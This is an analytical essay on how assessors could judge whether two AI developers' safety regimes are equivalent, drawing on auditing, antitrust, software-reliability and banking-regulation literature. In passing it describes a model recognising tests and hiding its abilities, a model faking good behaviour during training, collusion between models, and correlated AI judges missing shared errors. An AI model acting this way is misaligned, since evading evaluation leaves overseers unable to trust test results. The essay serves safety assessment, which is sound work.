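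Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a public body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, such as a fund that all developers contribute to but someone else controls. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, but these proposals would restrict auditors as well as give them more work.

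### What rivals may tell each other

Antitrust law limits the information that companies can exchange directly, which might otherwise seem the simplest way to compare two regimes. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and it can forbid them from exchanging information that would make such an agreement easier.

To meet its duty to match its competitors, Anthropic could need sensitive information of this kind, such as which of them will soon have a highly capable model. Telling a rival about a new jailbreak probably carries little antitrust risk, because it helps both companies protect the public and reveals little about their commercial plans. Telling a rival when a model will be ready is much riskier. If the two companies then agreed to delay their models, a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict supply, even if both had acted for safety reasons.

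The companies can reduce the risk by sharing only the information needed to compare safeguards, such as how often red teams succeed and how long fixes take, and leaving out prices, customers and release dates. Each company should decide for itself what to do with the result. These precautions would also suit the regular meetings promised in the accord, where the companies will discuss standards that could affect how quickly they release products.

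### Letting one assessor see both regimes

A trusted third party could get around several of these obstacles. It would examine both companies with the same tests, over the same period and with the same level of access, then tell each company and the public only the result. For example, Anthropic might learn that the share of attacks its safeguards stopped was 12 percentage points lower than OpenAI's, without learning how OpenAI's safeguards worked or what OpenAI planned to release. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who work with several developers to be able to make such direct comparisons and spread good practices among them.

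Using one assessor for both regimes removes the differences between auditors, but if that assessor overlooks a kind of attack, it will overlook it in both. EASA's reliance on the FAA before the 737 MAX crashes was dangerous for a similar reason. A second team could repeat part of the work without seeing the first team's results, which would cost much less than a full second audit.

A government body could be the third party, since it doesn't depend on developers for its income and may have legal powers to inspect them. But it may depend on politicians. The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Even if nobody tried to influence a result, a company that lost a comparison could claim that somebody had. A foreign government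 might also be reluctant to accept the verdict.

Brundage and colleagues would rather have private auditors do most of the auditing while governments set minimum requirements for competence and independence and punish negligent audits. They think most governments would struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that no single institution should hold too much power over AI. When two regimes are compared, the government could choose the auditor from an approved list and set the equivalence margin before the audit began.

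Assessors will have to keep repeating these checks. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to list the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings to lapse when an important assumption stops being true. A comparison of two companies depends on assumptions about both, so it lapses sooner than an audit of either. If each company makes an important change every two months on average, at unrelated times, the comparison will last about one month.

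## What a comparison cannot establish

Suppose one team examines both regimes with the same access, makes thousands of attempts on each, and finds that the candidate's shortfall on every listed hazard is almost certainly within the equivalence margin. The regimes may still protect people unequally, and even a correct finding may be out of date within months.

### Hazards missing from the list

An assessor can compare regimes only on hazards that somebody has thought of. Bank regulators learned this in 2008. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, explains that much lending had moved into "shadow banking", which did the same job as banks but outside the banking rules. The Federal Reserve collected almost no information about it. Shadow banking's liabilities peaked at about $22 trillion in 2007, against $14 trillion for traditional banks, although the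 $22 trillion is a gross figure and so exaggerates the difference. Two countries could have enforced the banking rules equally well and still differed greatly in their exposure to the panic that followed.

A regime can also create new hazards. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows ideas from bank regulation, warns that a body with enough power over AI developers could make them install backdoors, or punish those that fell out of political favour. An assessor who considered only dangers from AI models would miss this risk.

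The best response is to compare how well the regimes handle surprises. Some protections, such as being able to shut a model down quickly, help against almost any hazard. The assessor could invent a danger that neither developer has planned for, show both developers the same early signs, and measure how long each takes to act.

Past surprises are some guide too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider how far to trust a method that has succeeded in all *n* of its uses so far. If the assessor starts with no idea how good the method is, the expected chance of success next time is

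(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

A developer that had dealt well with all four of its previous unforeseen hazards would therefore have about an 83% chance of dealing well with the fifth. Littlewood and Strigini think such figures are probably optimistic, because the next case may not resemble the earlier ones. Whatever the figure, the assessor should list the hazards that a finding covers, so that nobody takes it to cover others.

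### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Two regimes may rely on the same benchmarks, contractors and training methods. If both conclude that a model is safe, an assessor might count this as two independent opinions when it is closer to one.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that each regime's tests miss 20% of dangerous models and never flag a harmless one.

| Result | Chance that a dangerous model would get this result | Chance that this model is dangerous |
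|---|---|---|
| One regime passes the model | 20% | 2.2% |
| Both pass it, and their blind spots are unrelated | 4% | 0.4% |
| Both pass it, and the second misses 80% of what the first misses | 16% | 1.7% |
| Both pass it, and their blind spots are identical | 20% | 2.2% |

In the last row, the second regime's approval adds nothing. That could happen if a model recognised both regimes' tests and hid its abilities in each.

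Even regimes that share nothing may miss the same dangers, because some dangers are harder to detect than others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain this with programs that separate teams write for the same job. Let θ (theta) be the share of all the programs the teams might have written that would fail on a given input. For two programs chosen at random,

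chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In an invented example, every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, but up to 70% of programs would fail on the hardest ones. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail about 0.003% of the time, but they both fail 0.37% of the time, over 100 times as often. When the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second is likely to fail as well.

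AI models also tend to make the same mistakes, which matters because developers use them to grade tests and monitor other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models, even from different companies, had more errors in common. Models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves.

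Forecasting studies support the same conclusion. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects, since some questions mislead almost everyone. This is a good reason not to attribute all the agreement to shared training data, but a danger that is hard for everyone to spot will still get past both regimes.

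Regimes that train their models differently may still have similar weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven training and design techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model learning early on to fake good behaviour. They judged that training on human feedback was vulnerable to five of the conditions, and that training on feedback from another AI was vulnerable to the same five and also to collusion between the two models. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiment.

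An assessor can list everything the two regimes share, then test both with a method that neither helped to develop. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Design Diversity* (2001) gives a rough upper limit on how often two systems fail together, which is the highest plausible failure rate of one system multiplied by the probability of the flaw most likely to be present. If a regime misses at most 5% of dangerous models, and no particular blind spot has more than a 30% chance of occurring in a regime, then on average at most 1.5% of dangerous models should get past both regimes. The calculation assumes that each regime acquires its flaws independently, so it doesn't apply to regimes that use the same tests.

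### Safeguards that depend on their surroundings

A safeguard that works at one company may work badly at another. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about software, whose reliability depends on how people use it. Suppose two developers use the same classifier, which misses 1% of harmful requests in English and 10% in other languages. If 95% of the harmful requests developer A receives are in English, the classifier misses about 1.5% of them. If only half of the harmful requests developer B receives are in English, it misses 5.5%. An assessor who knew the error rate for each language could work out B's figure from A's tests, but only if B's attackers used similar tricks to A's.

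Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Airbus runs differently written programs side by side in the flight controls of some aircraft, so that one can detect another's errors. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against this for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing relied on that communication to catch errors in the requirements, so copying Airbus's safeguard would have weakened one that Boeing already had.

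Local law can also change how well a safeguard works. An anonymous reporting line protects less in a country where a company can dismiss anyone it suspects of using the line. Privacy law may prevent a company from keeping a promise to show auditors every conversation. An assessor therefore has to test an imported safeguard in its new setting, and should state which languages, customers and laws the finding depends on.

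### How soon a finding expires

A clean record supports only a short prediction, even if neither regime changes. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

For an observer who knows only that a safeguard has had six clean months, the chance of another six is 50%, and the observer can be 90% sure of only the next 20 days. An assessor who understands why the safeguard works can justify a later expiry date, but that confidence comes more from the explanation and its supporting evidence than from the clean record.

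When a safeguard changes, some of the old evidence may no longer apply. A fix for one flaw can introduce a worse one, so the cautious approach is to treat the repaired system as new. To be 99% confident that a filter fails on fewer than one request in 1,000, an assessor needs about 4,600 representative requests in a row without a failure. With this approach, a developer that updated its filter weekly would have to repeat the test every week. Automation makes this possible, but *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that the results then depend on whether the simulated tests and the program that marks them can be trusted.

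A new model is a bigger problem because engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Nobody can calculate, then, how much of the evidence about the last model applies to the next. Engineers in other fields often deal with this by changing only a few parts of a trusted design at a time. AI developers could do the same with their safeguards, though not easily with the model itself.

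A finding therefore needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner. For example, it might last until 1 March, or until either company replaces its classifier, gives its model a new tool or releases a model that scores higher on an agreed test.

### No exchange rate between hazards

Suppose the reference regime leaves 20 expected deaths a year from biological attacks and 5 from loss of control, while the candidate leaves 5 and 10. The candidate has the lower total, 15 against 25, but is worse on loss of control. Someone who gives a death from loss of control more than three times the weight of a death from a biological attack would rank the reference regime higher.

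An assessor could reasonably choose such a weight because losing control of an AI system might be irreversible, and because the estimate of 10 deaths might be little better than a guess. Others would count every death equally. Measurement cannot settle this disagreement, and an assessor who reports only the totals has implicitly chosen a weight of one.

The assessor can avoid the choice by testing for equivalence on each hazard separately and requiring the candidate to pass on every one. With a margin of 2 deaths for each hazard, this candidate would pass on biological attacks and fail on loss of control. If the safeguards against the two hazards were separate enough, a regulator could then make a partial finding and relieve the developer of its duties on biological attacks only.

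This rule can reject a candidate that is equally safe. If such a candidate had an 80% chance of passing each of eight independent comparisons, it would have only a 17% chance of passing all eight. Enough evidence to raise each chance to 98% would raise the chance of passing all eight to about 85%. More troubling, the rule rejects the candidate in the example even though that candidate might save ten lives a year. In such a case, the assessor should report that the verdict changes at a weight of three and leave the choice to a government that voters can hold to account.

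### Asking for more when the evidence is thin

A poorly measured hazard should make it harder for the candidate to pass. Let *D* be the best estimate of how many more deaths a year the candidate leaves than the reference, and *s* the standard error of that estimate. At 95% confidence, the candidate passes if

*D* + 1.645*s* ≤ δ

If the equivalence margin δ is 10 deaths and the standard error is 2, the candidate can look up to 6.7 deaths worse and still pass. If the standard error is 10, it has to look about 6.5 deaths better. The equivalence margin is the same in both cases, but the safety margin, which allows for uncertainty, grows from about 3 deaths to 16. An assessor who widened the equivalence margin because a hazard was hard to measure would be most lenient towards the least understood regimes.

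The standard error includes only the uncertainty the assessor has measured. A shared blind spot won't show up in it, so the assessor has to add an allowance by judgement and should publish its size.

The party that would gain relief from its duties should have to supply the missing evidence. For example, according to Littlewood and colleagues, civil aviation guidelines let a manufacturer offer diverse software in place of some standard checks, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate the specific benefits it claims. A small developer with a good regime may not be able to afford such proof, but a regulator could pay for some of the testing without lowering the standard.

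Sometimes nobody can supply enough evidence to show that a safety requirement has been met. Littlewood and Strigini criticised an aviation software standard that, as they paraphrased it, required a very low probability of failure and then accepted some other, insufficient method because nobody could prove the probability was that low. They would rather openly set a less demanding requirement, as a political decision about acceptable risk. Some engineers they respect reject probabilities for design flaws because they think using them invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that it is useful to calculate how little confidence the evidence supports. For AI, such calculations may most often show that the evidence supports little confidence.

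### When developers design for the test

When a finding of equivalence brings relief from duties, developers have a reason to aim for the finding itself. Romano describes how banks responded to rules on how much capital they had to hold by packaging loans and selling them to investors, partly because the rules applied to loans that stayed on their own books. The same rules made the resulting securities attractive for banks to hold, so banks could comply while risk in the system grew.

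An AI developer could train its classifier on the assessor's known attacks. The classifier might then block 99% of those attacks but only 70% of new ones. The assessor should keep some attacks secret and write new ones for each test. If the old and new attacks are equally difficult, the gap between the results shows how far the developer has trained for the test.

A developer can also weaken its regime after passing. If the reference regime leaves 50 expected deaths a year and the margin is 25, a developer whose candidate regime also leaves 50 could cut safeguards until it left 75 and still pass. The regulator could make the relief conditional on keeping the level of protection the candidate had when it was tested. That would stop the decline, but developers might then avoid showing their best safeguards for fear of having to keep them forever. A fixed term would reduce that worry.

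*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that if stricter requirements begin at a capability threshold, developers may hide their progress or rush to reach the threshold first. Unannounced tests would help, as would withdrawing the relief from any developer that concealed a result.

### Variety or uniformity

Romano's argument against uniform banking rules suggests a risk in requiring every AI developer to follow the same regime, even though doing so would avoid the difficulty of establishing equivalence. International capital rules encouraged banks around the world to hold similar assets, so a mistake in the rules affected banks everywhere. For example, close to half the sponsors of a $1.2 trillion market in short-term debt, much of it funding American mortgage securities, were outside the United States. Updating the rules was also slow because many countries had to agree. Goodhart and Wagner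 (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, complain that the reforms after the crisis still overlooked the danger of banks becoming alike.

Engineers have long used variety to protect against what they don't know. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, observes that they use more of it as the uncertainty or the stakes rise. Even the Knight and Leveson experiment, in which separately written programs often failed together, gave some support for variety. The researchers ran 27 programs on a million test cases. Groups of three that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

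Those programs all checked the same cases, whereas each AI developer's regime mostly protects against its own models. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance a year of a disastrous failure. If they use the same regime and always fail together, the chance of at least one disaster is 1%, and so is the chance of two. If their regimes fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2%, and the chance of two is only 0.01%. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases. Different regimes are better if the world could cope with one failure but not with two at once, while a shared regime is better if a single failure, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

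When regimes differ, attackers can also choose which to target, and developers can choose which rules to work under. The EU's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI products under official supervision, may differ from country to country. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that some developers will pick those that seem least strict. This can happen even when regulators aim for the same standard. If five regulators varied randomly around it, a developer that chose the most lenient would face, on average, a standard about 1.2 standard deviations below the intended one. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid "a race to the bottom".

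The case for uniformity is strongest for the level of protection and the standard of evidence, because developers would try to lower both by choosing a more lenient regime. Variety is easiest to justify in tests and monitoring, especially where two teams check the same model and either can report a problem. Governments could set a common minimum for protection and evidence, and encourage assessors to use different methods for testing and monitoring.

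*For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* proposes allowing departures from common banking rules. Other regulators would review each departure before it began, monitor its effects, and disallow it if it increased the risk to the financial system. A finding of equivalence could work the same way for AI. But regulators can't wait for a catastrophe to show that a departure was a mistake, so they would have to decide in advance which near misses or red-team results would end it.
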